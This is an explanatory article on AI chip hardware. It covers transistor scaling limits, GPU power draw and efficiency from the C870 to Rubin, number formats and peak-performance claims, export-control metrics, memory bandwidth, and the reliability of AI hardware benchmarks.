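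TSMC's N2 and Intel's 18A use nanosheets, thin horizontal strips of silicon stacked above one another, each surrounded by the gate. Nanosheets are a wider form of nanowires, which *Considerations for Ultimate CMOS Scaling* (Kuhn, 2012) compared with FinFETs as candidates for later transistors. Surrounding the strips lets manufacturers shorten the gate further before leakage becomes excessive, and wider strips carry more current. Even with perfect gate control, a nanosheet transistor at room temperature needs 60 millivolts of gate voltage for each tenfold change in current.

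That limit rules out a return to Dennard's voltages. Logic density rose at least 14-fold between Intel's "22nm" node and N2, which corresponds to a κ of about 3.8. Dennard's rules would have cut the supply from 0.8 volts to 0.21 volts and the threshold from 250 millivolts to 66 millivolts. At that threshold, even an ideal transistor would leak about a thirteenth of its threshold current when off, which is too much for a chip with billions of transistors.

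Cooling would lower the limit, since *kT*/*q* falls with temperature. At 77 kelvins, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, the limit would be about 15 millivolts instead of 60. Dennard and colleagues listed low-temperature operation as a possible direction in 2006, but refrigeration also uses power.

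## Power draw, power density and energy per operation

Under Dennard scaling, engineers could estimate a chip's power from the size of its transistors. Now they have to look up each product's power, usually given as thermal design power (TDP), the heat in watts that the cooling system must be able to remove. A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, so TDP is also a rough estimate of its power draw.

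### How the measures differ

The manufacturer sets a chip's TDP before selling it. Measured draw is the electricity the chip actually uses while running a particular program, and it changes from moment to moment. Power density, the watts per unit of die area, indicates how hard it is to get the heat out of the silicon. Energy per operation relates power to speed:

energy per operation = power / operations per second

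Energy per operation is power divided by operations per second. One watt is one joule per second, so the result is in joules. Performance per watt is the inverse, the number of operations per joule.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, used the example of NVIDIA's H100, which has a TDP of 700 watts and a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (FP16). That comes to 0.71 picojoules per operation. The table compares it with two later NVIDIA GPUs, the B300 (the improved version of Blackwell) and Rubin:

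| | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDP | 700 W | 1,100 W | 1,800–2,300 W (reported) |
| Processor die area | 814 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | about 1,650 mm² (estimated) |
| Power density | 0.86 W/mm² | 0.7 W/mm² | 1.1–1.4 W/mm² |
| Peak FP16 operations per second | 989 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 4,000 trillion |
| Energy per FP16 operation | 0.71 pJ | 0.49 pJ | 0.45–0.58 pJ |

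Rubin's TDP is uncertain because NVIDIA's published specifications omit it. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* repeats an unofficial report that NVIDIA raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. The article also gives a memory bandwidth of 22.2 terabytes per second, but NVIDIA now lists 19.2, so the TDP may also have changed since then.

The B300 draws 57 percent more power than the H100 but has twice as much silicon, so its power density is lower. It also uses 31 percent less energy per operation. At 2.3 kilowatts, Rubin would be 78 percent faster than the B300, but it would have twice the power density and use 18 percent more energy per operation. At 1.8 kilowatts, it would use 8 percent less energy per operation than the B300.

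Efficiency also depends on the clock rate and voltage the manufacturer sets, for the same reason that two slow cores need less power than one fast one. Lowering both by 10 percent cuts switching power by 27 percent but speed by only 10 percent. A data centre with a fixed power supply could then run 37 percent more chips and do 23 percent more work. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* describes a 500-megawatt site that fits up to 30 percent more GPUs by running them below maximum power.

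A higher TDP can still be worthwhile. Tom's Hardware points out that the extra 500 watts could speed up Rubin's memory and links, or keep its clock from dropping under a long, heavy load. NVIDIA could also sell dies that need a higher voltage to reach full speed.

### What TDP leaves out

The same chip can have more than one TDP. According to Andy Sun's notes on NVIDIA's systems, the B200 has a TDP of 1,000 watts in one server design and up to 1,200 in another.

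TDP is also lower than a chip's peak power draw. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a textbook rule that TDP is about two-thirds of peak draw, which implies that a B300 could briefly draw 1,650 watts. The cooling system can absorb a short burst because metal and coolant take time to warm up, but the power supply has to deliver the full current immediately. Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* reports NVIDIA's claim that its power management can lower 50-millisecond peaks by about 20 percent.

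Dividing a GPU's peak speed by its TDP overstates its efficiency, because NVIDIA calculates peak speed at the boost clock, which the GPU can sustain only for a limited time before it exceeds its TDP and slows down.

A GPU's TDP covers the memory in its package as well as the processor dies. Ho and colleagues put the energy needed to read DRAM at about 5 picojoules per bit. At that rate, using Rubin's memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second would take about 770 watts, a third or more of its reported TDP, although its newer memory may need less energy per bit. Dividing the whole TDP by the area of the processor dies, as in the table above, therefore overstates the processor's power density.

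The rest of the server needs power too. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from a server maker, gives about 24 kilowatts for a server with eight Rubin GPUs and 190 to 230 kilowatts or more for a rack of 72. Both work out to roughly 3 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the CPUs and networking.

Data centres also use electricity for cooling and other overheads. Operators measure this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity the whole site uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. NVIDIA gives a PUE of 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Rubin, so overheads add 25 percent to the computing equipment's electricity use for Blackwell and 10 percent for Rubin.

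NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and everything that supports it. At a PUE of 1.1, about 2.3 kilowatts would reach the computing equipment, which is less than 2CRSi's figures require. The plan therefore depends on running many of the chips below maximum power. Yet NVIDIA's performance figure for the site is 40,000 times the peak speed of one GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026) concludes that the site's performance figures are estimates and that real programs will probably achieve much less.

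### The trend since 2007

Del Sozzo and colleagues took the fastest NVIDIA data-centre GPU of each year and fitted a constant growth rate of 8.6 percent a year to its TDP. The C870 had a TDP of 170.9 watts in 2007, and the B300 had one of 1,100 watts in 2025. Across all 102 data-centre GPUs in their dataset, TDP rose only 4.6 percent a year. Many of those GPUs are standard plug-in (PCIe) cards, which can receive only about 300 watts without a more specialised power supply.

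The fitted rate understates the recent increase. Growth of 8.6 percent a year for 18 years would multiply TDP by 4.4, but TDP rose 6.4-fold. From the H100 to Rubin, it has doubled every 2.3 to 2.9 years if the reported wattages are right. Part of this increase comes from adding a second die, and TDP per die has risen by only 29 to 64 percent. AMD's accelerators are in the same range. The MI355X has a TDP of about 1,400 watts, 1.27 times that of the B300, and Tom's Hardware expects its successor, the MI455X, to need about 1,700 watts.

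Performance grew much faster than power. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 performance per watt rose 55.4 percent a year. The two end points give a slower rate. The C870 had 128 cores running at 1.35 gigahertz, each able to do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, for a total of 346 billion operations per second:

C870: 170.9 W / 346 billion per second = 494 pJ per operation

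B300: 1,100 W / 2,250 trillion per second = 0.49 pJ per operation

Energy per operation fell about 1,000-fold in 18 years. That is ten halvings, or a 47 percent annual rise in performance per watt. The fitted rate would imply a 2,800-fold drop over the same period. Much of the gain came in 2016 and 2017, when NVIDIA introduced FP16 arithmetic and then tensor cores, circuits that multiply small tables of numbers. A jump near the middle of a series makes a fitted trend steeper than the line between its end points.

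Part of the 1,000-fold gain comes from switching from 32-bit numbers (FP32) to 16-bit numbers (FP16). The C870 had no FP16 hardware, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used its FP32 speed. By their rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so the switch accounts for one of the ten halvings in energy per operation.

But the change of format also gave programs access to the tensor cores. Rubin performs 4,000 trillion FP16 operations per second on its tensor cores but only 130 trillion FP32 operations per second outside them. If it drew its full reported TDP, each FP32 operation would take 14 to 18 picojoules, 28 to 36 times less than on the C870. Shorter numbers and tensor cores together explain about half of the halvings in energy per operation between the C870 and Rubin. Their share may be somewhat smaller, because a program that uses only the FP32 cores may draw less than the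 full TDP.

### Koomey's law

The longest record of computing efficiency begins in 1946 with ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) divided the number of computations each machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour, based on measured power rather than TDP. They found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009, a trend now known as Koomey's law.

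For personal computers, efficiency doubled every 1.52 years and performance every 1.50, so a typical machine's power at full load hardly changed. Dennard scaling can explain much of the efficiency gain, but efficiency was already rising before the microchip, doubling every 1.35 years in the vacuum-tube era. Heat made the tubes unreliable, so designers had a strong reason to reduce power.

The trend had already slowed by the time the paper came out. Koomey reanalysed the same data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000. He attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Over a decade, efficiency grows 83-fold with a doubling time of 1.57 years but 14-fold with one of 2.6 years.

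Supercomputers show a similar slowdown. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto et al., 2024) found that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023, and their performance every 1.85 years. Performance is efficiency times power, so their power draw must have doubled about every 9.6 years.

The GPU data are not good evidence against this, even though their growth of 55.4 percent a year is a doubling every 1.57 years, exactly Koomey's original rate. The match is a coincidence, because Koomey and colleagues compared machines on general computations, whereas the GPU trend switches from FP32 to FP16 and from ordinary cores to tensor cores. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) used only FP32 speeds without tensor cores and found that the efficiency of AI accelerators had doubled every 3.0 years.

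Full-load efficiency is also a poor measure of a computer that is mostly idle. Koomey and colleagues noted that business servers typically run near full load only 5 to 15 percent of the time. Koomey and Sam Naffziger of AMD later found that efficiency in typical use rose faster than full-load efficiency between 2008 and 2016, because newer computers used less power when idle. The difference matters less for AI accelerators, since their owners try to keep such expensive chips busy.

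### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Much of a chip's energy goes into moving numbers to the circuits that use them. Ho and colleagues collected typical energies from earlier studies, which the last column converts to the cost for one 16-bit number:

| Step | Energy | For a 16-bit number |
|---|---|---|
| One FP16 operation | 0.15 pJ | 0.15 pJ |
| Sending a bit across the chip | 0.6 pJ | 9.6 pJ |
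| Sending a bit off the chip | 1–10 pJ | 16–160 pJ |
| Reading a bit from DRAM | 5 pJ | 80 pJ |

Fetching a number from DRAM takes about 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. The reason is that a wire has capacitance, and changing its voltage takes energy:

energy = ½ × capacitance × voltage²

According to Ho and colleagues, wires on a chip have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and this barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Charging one centimetre of wire to 0.7 volts therefore takes about 0.5 picojoules, close to the table's figure for crossing a chip. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but sending a signal across the die still takes about as much energy as before.

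Chips reduce the memory-read energy per operation by using each number many times before replacing it. At its peak rates, an H100 reads 3.3 terabytes from memory and performs 989 trillion operations each second, which is about 600 operations for each 16-bit number read. The 80 picojoules per read therefore come to 0.13 picojoules per operation. Adding 0.15 for the arithmetic gives 0.28, so about 60 percent of the H100's 0.71 picojoules per operation must go to other things, such as moving data within the chip, control circuits and leakage. This split is rough because the energies in the table come from different chips.

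A program that uses each number once consumes the full 80 picojoules. Better memory use can therefore raise a system's useful output per joule even if the arithmetic is no more efficient. In NVIDIA's measurement, a Rubin rack running AI agents processed up to 30 times as many tokens (pieces of text) per megawatt as a rack of B300s (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). Rubin's FP16 operations per joule are within 20 percent of the B300's. Tokens per megawatt also reflect shorter numbers, faster links and better software, and the gain depends on the task. On another AI model, NVIDIA claims a gain of up to 10-fold over the original Blackwell rack.

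### Getting the heat out

In steady operation, a chip's temperature depends on its power and on how easily heat can escape:

chip temperature = coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance

Thermal resistance is the temperature difference needed to drive one watt of heat from the chip to the coolant. Suppose a chip has to stay below 85 °C and its cooling water arrives at 45 °C. The resistance can then be at most 0.057 °C per watt if the chip draws 700 watts, and at most 0.017 °C per watt if it draws 2,300. Spreading the power over a larger die lowers the resistance because the heat has more area to escape through.

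Removing 2,300 watts of heat from one chip takes about 3.3 litres of water per minute or 190 litres of air per second if the coolant warms by 10 °C. A rack of 72 such chips would need nearly 14 cubic metres of air per second for the GPUs alone. ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 '베라 루빈' 시대 임박…고전력에 서버·클라우드 판 바뀐다* (2026) reports an industry view that chips above 1,000 watts are hard to run reliably in conventional air-cooled servers. NVIDIA designed the Rubin racks for liquid cooling only.

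Water at 45 °C leaves the chip less room to warm up than colder water would, but it can save the energy of running a chiller, the refrigeration machine that many data centres use. The water is usually warmer than the outside air, so it can release its heat there directly. This helps explain the lower PUE that NVIDIA gives for Rubin.

### The physical floor

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. The lost disorder has to reappear in the surroundings as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this heat is at least

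*kT* ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

at a room temperature *T* of 300 kelvins, where *k* is again Boltzmann's constant. Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is *kT* without the factor ln 2, but their final estimate does not depend on the difference. One FP16 operation on a B300 takes about 170 million times the Landauer limit.

An operation involves many bits, so its energy use could never fall to the limit for a single bit. The physicist Richard Feynman estimated in 1985 that computers switching with electrons could become 10¹¹ times as efficient. Koomey and colleagues calculated that efficiency had improved by a factor of 40,000 by 2009, which left a factor of 2.5 million still to gain.

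Ho and colleagues made a narrower estimate, for the CMOS technology that chips use today. They considered an operation on 4-bit numbers (FP4) and estimated a range for each source of energy use:

- A transistor that switches reliably needs 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit.
- A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which about a tenth switch in each operation. With control circuits and other overhead, the number that switch could be anywhere from 30 to 3,000.
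- Each switching transistor also charges at least one wire, with an average length of 12.5 to 190 nanometres, to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

They repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and calculated the total energy for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five. To compare this with the H100, which has no FP4 arithmetic, they assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits. An FP16 operation then takes 16 times as much energy as an FP4 one, and the limit is 207 times the H100's efficiency.

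Later chips allow a comparison in FP4 itself:

| GPU | FP16 operations per joule | Room left in FP16 | FP4 operations per joule | Room left in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 trillion | 207× | none | |
| B300 | 2.0 trillion | 144× | 12.7 trillion | 369× |
| Rubin at 1.8 kW | 2.2 trillion | 132× | 19.4 trillion | 242× |
| Rubin at 2.3 kW | 1.7 trillion | 169× | 15.2 trillion | 309× |

The two formats give different results because switching from FP16 to FP4 raises efficiency only about 6-fold on the B300 and 9-fold on Rubin, not the 16-fold expected from the square rule. That rule describes multiplier circuits, but the energy needed to move a number rises only in proportion to its bit width. The FP4 figures are the better test because Ho and colleagues made their estimate for FP4.

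No chip is close enough to the limit to confirm or refute it. If efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, Rubin's successors would reach it after 21 or 22 years, in the late 2040s. If the limit is off by a factor of five, that date would move by about six years. Reversible circuits, which recover the energy stored in their transistors and wires instead of turning it into heat, could in principle exceed the limit, but they would require a very different chip design.

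## Peak performance, number formats and performance in use

Efficiency figures such as operations per joule usually use a chip's peak performance, the number of operations it could complete in a second if all its arithmetic circuits worked on every clock tick. Specification sheets give the peak in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. One TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. A single chip has several peaks, which can differ by a factor of more than 50 depending on which circuits do the arithmetic and how many bits each number has.

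### How manufacturers calculate the peak

The calculation needs only three quantities:

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock rate

NVIDIA's V100 has 5,120 ordinary cores for 32-bit numbers and a boost clock of 1.53 gigahertz. Each core does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the peak is 5,120 × 2 × 1.53 billion, or 15.7 TFLOP/s.

The V100 also has 640 tensor cores, or matrix units. Each multiplies two 4×4 tables of 16-bit numbers and adds a third table to the result. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that this takes 64 multiply-and-add steps, all in one cycle. These count as 128 operations, so the second peak is 640 × 128 × 1.53 billion, or 125 TFLOP/s.

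The eightfold difference comes partly from the shorter numbers and partly from sharing work. The two tables being multiplied contain 32 numbers, and the tensor core uses each of them four times. An ordinary core would need 64 instructions and would have to fetch the inputs for each one. Larger tables increase the saving, because multiplying two *n*×*n* tables takes *n*³ steps on only 2*n*² numbers. Later tensor cores accept larger tables. A tensor core can only multiply tables, so a program's other steps still run on the ordinary cores.

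A program cannot exceed the peak and usually falls well short of it. The formula assumes that no unit waits for data and that the chip stays at its boost clock, which it can sustain only briefly.

### Number formats and sparsity

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some bits give an exponent, which sets the range of sizes the format can represent, and the rest give a fraction, which sets the precision. The common formats divide their bits as follows:

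| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 | 10 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| FP8 (one of two versions) | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| FP4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Numbers with fewer bits need smaller multipliers and less wiring, and more of them can be moved with the same memory traffic. But FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make it usable, chips apply block scaling, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* defines as giving each small group of numbers a shared scale factor. With a factor of 0.002, for example, the eight magnitudes run from 0 to 0.012. The factors also take up memory. In NVIDIA's version of FP4, 16 numbers share an 8-bit factor, which raises the average storage per number from 4 bits to 4.5.

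Structured sparsity raises the advertised speed further. If at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in a table are zero, the tensor cores can skip multiplying by zero and finish in half the time. Manufacturers count the skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them, which doubles the peak. To benefit, a developer has to set half of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to zero in this pattern without making the model much worse.

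The H100's specifications show how these features add up. The table uses peaks from Epoch AI, with the sparsity doubling in the last row:

| Arithmetic on an H100 | Peak | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 67 TFLOP/s | |
| TF32, tensor cores | 495 TFLOP/s | 7.4× |
| FP16, tensor cores | 989 TFLOP/s | 2× |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 2× |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 TFLOP/s | 2× |

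The last figure is 59 times the first, on the same chip. Across the accelerators that Epoch AI examined, FP16 on tensor cores was on average about eight times as fast as FP32 on the same chip. Peak FP32 speed was doubling every 2.3 years, so a user who switched from FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores gained the equivalent of about seven years of progress.

Whether a user can switch to a shorter format depends on the task. According to SemiAnalysis, developers train most models in BF16 and check the accuracy of shorter formats against it. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers (FP64). Del Sozzo and colleagues found that NVIDIA's FP64 performance peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then declined. AMD's MI355X is 1.12 times as fast as NVIDIA's B300 in FP16 but 63 times as fast in FP64.

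### Is a 4-bit operation worth a quarter of a 16-bit one?

Total Processing Performance (TPP) is an attempt to put different formats on one scale. The United States Department of Commerce uses it to decide which chips need an export licence:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per number

The rules exclude sparsity and use the number format that gives the highest TPP. In October 2022 they covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and fast enough links to other chips. NVIDIA's A100, with 312 TFLOP/s in FP16, has a TPP of 4,992. Later versions also set limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by die area.

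Multiplying by the number of bits treats one 16-bit operation as equal to two 8-bit operations or four 4-bit ones. If chips followed this rule, each would have the same TPP in every format. The H100 does, but the B300 does not:

| | FP16 | 8-bit | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 peak | 989 TFLOP/s | 1,979 TFLOP/s | none |
| H100 peak × bits | 15,800 | 15,800 | |
| B300 peak | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 4,500 TFLOP/s | 14,000 TFLOP/s |
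| B300 peak × bits | 36,000 | 36,000 | 56,000 |

NVIDIA gave the B300 extra FP4 hardware, so it is 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, instead of twice as fast. By this chip's speed, an FP4 operation is worth about a sixth of an FP16 operation. The ratio is close to a quarter by memory traffic, and would be about a sixteenth by the energy of the multiplier circuit alone. None of these ratios measures the value to a user, which depends on how accurate the model is in FP4. An FP4 operation is as useful as an FP16 one if the model answers equally well, but the extra speed is worthless if the answers become too inaccurate.

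The choice of number format affects how far the B300 appears to outperform the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory that the United States agreed in December 2025 to let NVIDIA sell to approved foreign customers. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200, but that figure uses the B300's speed in FP4 and the H200's speed in longer formats. With both chips in FP16, the ratio is 2.3.

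Researchers who count the world's AI chips often convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses each chip's peak 8-bit speed for the conversion and reports a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. On this measure, a B300 counts as about 2.3 H100s (4,500 / 1,979).

Converting capacity to H100-equivalents is more informative than counting chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second. Their combined capacity doubled to two million H100-equivalents because the newer chips were also faster. But the conversion leaves out FP4 hardware, memory and links between chips. It also depends on the choice of 8 bits. A B300 running in FP4 would perform as many operations as seven H100s running in FP8.

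### Taking Huang's law apart

Mixing number formats has its largest effect in Huang's law, which is named after NVIDIA's chief executive and is a counterpart to Moore's law. In the version NVIDIA presented in 2024, AI performance rose 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s in FP16 on the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity on the B200 in 2024.

Sparsity accounts for a factor of two and the shorter numbers for a factor of four. (Unlike the B300, the B200 follows the rule that halving the bits doubles the speed.) Dividing by both leaves 2,500 TFLOP/s, which is 132 times the P100's speed:

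| Comparison | Total gain | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As NVIDIA presents it | 1,053× | 139% | 0.8 years |
| Without sparsity | 526× | 119% | 0.9 years |
| Without sparsity, both in FP16 | 132× | 84% | 1.1 years |
| V100 to B200 in FP16, 2017–2024 | 20× | 53% | 1.6 years |

The last row starts a year later, with the V100's 125 TFLOP/s, when tensor cores had already raised FP16 performance 6.6-fold over the P100. A forecast that uses 84 percent a year therefore assumes that engineers will keep finding improvements as large as the tensor core. Even the 53 percent rate includes gains from the B200's second die and higher power.

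Number formats cannot keep getting shorter for long either. NVIDIA halved the number of bits twice in those eight years, from 16 to 8 and then to 4, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues make the same objection and add that the law is based on only five GPUs.

### Why two studies of the same trend disagree

Estimates of performance growth differ even when the number format is fixed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 performance grew 62 percent a year across 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They compare this with 36 percent a year in Epoch AI's data. Over ten years, these rates compound to gains of 127-fold and 22-fold.

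The two groups studied different chips. Epoch AI's dataset includes accelerators from many companies. It had about 170 devices at the time of the comparison and now has over 180. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it gives rarely used chips as much weight as the ones that dominate the market. Their own sample is more uniform, but it covers only the products of one very successful company.

Epoch AI fits separate trends to ordinary cores and tensor cores, while Del Sozzo and colleagues fit a single trend to the fastest hardware on each GPU. Their series therefore includes the jump from FP32 on ordinary cores to FP16 on tensor cores, which makes the fitted line steeper, as it did for performance per watt.

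A rough calculation shows how much steeper. If the data points are spread evenly over *T* years and the series jumps by a factor *J* halfway through, the jump adds

1.5 × ln *J* / *T*

to the fitted continuous growth rate. Epoch AI's average gain from FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores was eightfold, and the series covers 18 years, so the jump adds 1.5 × 2.08 / 18, or 0.17. Growth of 36 percent a year is a continuous rate of 0.31. Together they make 0.48, which is 62 percent a year.

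The exact match is partly luck, since the real GPUs are not evenly spread over time. But pooling the two kinds of core would produce a difference of this size even if the choice of chips had no effect.

Del Sozzo and colleagues defend pooling by arguing that both kinds of core compete for space on the die, so a designer can trade one for the other. Their figure describes the actual gain in peak speed for a customer who bought a new GPU every few years to train neural networks. Separate trends are a safer basis for a forecast because they do not extrapolate the gain from a one-time invention.

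Other choices widen the range further. In a study of AI and productivity, Baily and colleagues included GPUs for laptops and desktops and counted only the ordinary cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite their result along with the others:

| Estimate | Chips | Performance counted | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baily and colleagues | NVIDIA and AMD GPUs of all classes | FP32, ordinary cores | 23% | 3.3 years |
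| Epoch AI | AI accelerators from many makers | FP16, separate trends | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | FP16, pooled | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | FP16, pooled, with sparsity | 73% | 1.3 years |
| Huang's law | Five NVIDIA GPUs | Shortest format, with sparsity | 139% | 0.8 years |

### Memory bandwidth and the roofline model

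These rates are all for arithmetic. Memory has improved much more slowly, and engineers call the widening gap the memory wall. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth grew 23 percent a year across the same 102 GPUs, doubling every 3.4 years. In Epoch AI's earlier sample, it doubled about every four years.

The roofline model shows when this gap matters. It puts an upper limit on a program's speed using one property of the program, its arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory:

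highest possible speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line until it reaches the peak and then stays flat, like the outline of a roof. An H100 can perform about 600 FP16 operations for each two-byte number it reads, so the line flattens at about 300 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits speed below that intensity, and the peak arithmetic rate limits it above.

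Take a language model with 20 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 40 gigabytes, on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. To produce a token, the chip has to read every weight once, and it performs two operations with each. It also reads a cache of intermediate results for the text so far. Suppose the cache takes one gigabyte per user. The chip can serve several users with a single reading of the weights, but each user has a separate cache:

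| Users at once | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users | Speed | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 GB | 12.4 ms | 80 | 3.2 TFLOP/s | 0.3% |
| 10 | 50 GB | 15.2 ms | 660 | 26 TFLOP/s | 2.7% |
| 30 | 70 GB | 21.2 ms | 1,410 | 57 TFLOP/s | 5.7% |

With 30 users, the intensity is 1.2 trillion operations divided by 70 gigabytes, or 17 operations per byte, far below the corner at 300. More users would raise it, but the memory is almost full. In this example, doubling the chip's peak FLOP/s would not produce any more tokens. Storing the weights and caches in 8 bits would double the output, because the chip would read half as many bytes.

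When a model reads a user's prompt, it can process all the tokens together. For a 2,000-token prompt, it uses each weight 2,000 times each time it loads that weight from memory. The intensity is then about 2,000 operations per byte, and arithmetic speed sets the limit. The same model on the same chip can therefore be limited by bandwidth at one moment and by FLOP/s the next.

TPP does not include memory bandwidth. The H20, which NVIDIA designed mainly for export, has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. But its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, about a fifth higher than the H100's, so it would generate tokens faster in the example above.

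The long-run trend also hides a recent change. Because shorter numbers take up fewer bytes, the fairest comparison is the number of operations a chip can perform for each number it reads:

| GPU | Format | Peak | Memory bandwidth | Operations per number read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C870 (2007) | FP32 | 0.35 TFLOP/s | 0.077 TB/s | 18 |
| V100 (2017) | FP16 | 125 TFLOP/s | 0.9 TB/s | 280 |
| H100 (2022) | FP16 | 989 TFLOP/s | 3.3 TB/s | 600 |
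| B300 (2025) | FP16 | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 8 TB/s | 560 |
| B300 (2025) | FP4 | 14,000 TFLOP/s | 8 TB/s | 880 |
| Rubin (2026) | FP16 | 4,000 TFLOP/s | 19.2 TB/s | 420 |

Since the H100 in 2022, NVIDIA has increased bandwidth faster than FP16 arithmetic, and with Rubin the imbalance between them has shrunk by almost a third. However, the B300's extra FP4 hardware widened the imbalance for programs that use it.

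### Utilisation and benchmarks

Utilisation is the share of the peak that a program achieves. Epoch AI cites 20 to 70 percent for training neural networks and 5 to 20 percent for common supercomputer programs. The percentage depends on the number format of the peak and whether that peak assumes sparsity. A program that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second on an H100 reaches 40 percent of the FP16 peak but 10 percent of the 8-bit peak with sparsity.

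Benchmarks avoid the problem by timing a complete task. The best known for AI hardware is MLPerf, in which companies run the same set of models on their own systems and the industry group MLCommons publishes the results. Software also affects the time, so the results don't measure hardware alone. In the November 2026 training round, AMD gained about 20 percent on unchanged hardware and NVIDIA between 20 and 85 percent, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. In an earlier round for inference, the running of finished models, NVIDIA claimed that software alone had made one system 2.7 times as fast in six months, according to The Decoder. A chip can therefore perform much worse in a test at launch than in one a year later.

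Companies also choose which tests to enter and how many chips to use. NVIDIA's largest entry in the November round used 10,240 GPUs and AMD's used 128. Hardwareluxx found only one test that allowed a clean three-way comparison.

AMD has since said that its MI455X generates up to 30 percent more tokens per second than NVIDIA's Rubin. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* points out that AMD compared its own laboratory measurement from October with a result NVIDIA had published earlier. The test also measured total output with all requests available at once, which is a poor guide to how long a user would wait for an answer.

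AI agents work through a task in many steps and call other programs along the way, which has made older inference tests less representative. An agent's context grows with each step, and the system has to keep it in memory or recompute it. SemiAnalysis notes that tests with a single request of fixed length mainly reflect the basic speed of the chip and its software, while long conversations also strain memory capacity and the movement of data between kinds of memory. The 2026 paper *Heterogeneous Computing* argues that agent workloads differ so much in the ratio of arithmetic to memory that data centres will need several kinds of hardware.

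AA-AgentPerf, a newer benchmark, replays recorded coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can serve at once without falling below a set speed. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system, which links 72 B300-class GPUs, served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200. The speed threshold may account for part of this ratio, because a system that falls slightly short of it has to serve far fewer agents at once, even if its total output is fairly high.

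### Capacity for agents has grown faster than FLOP/s

In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), Jason Li of Epoch AI introduced an index that combines arithmetic with memory and the links between chips. Li then applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far. He reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that their total capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak 8-bit performance grew 2.6-fold.

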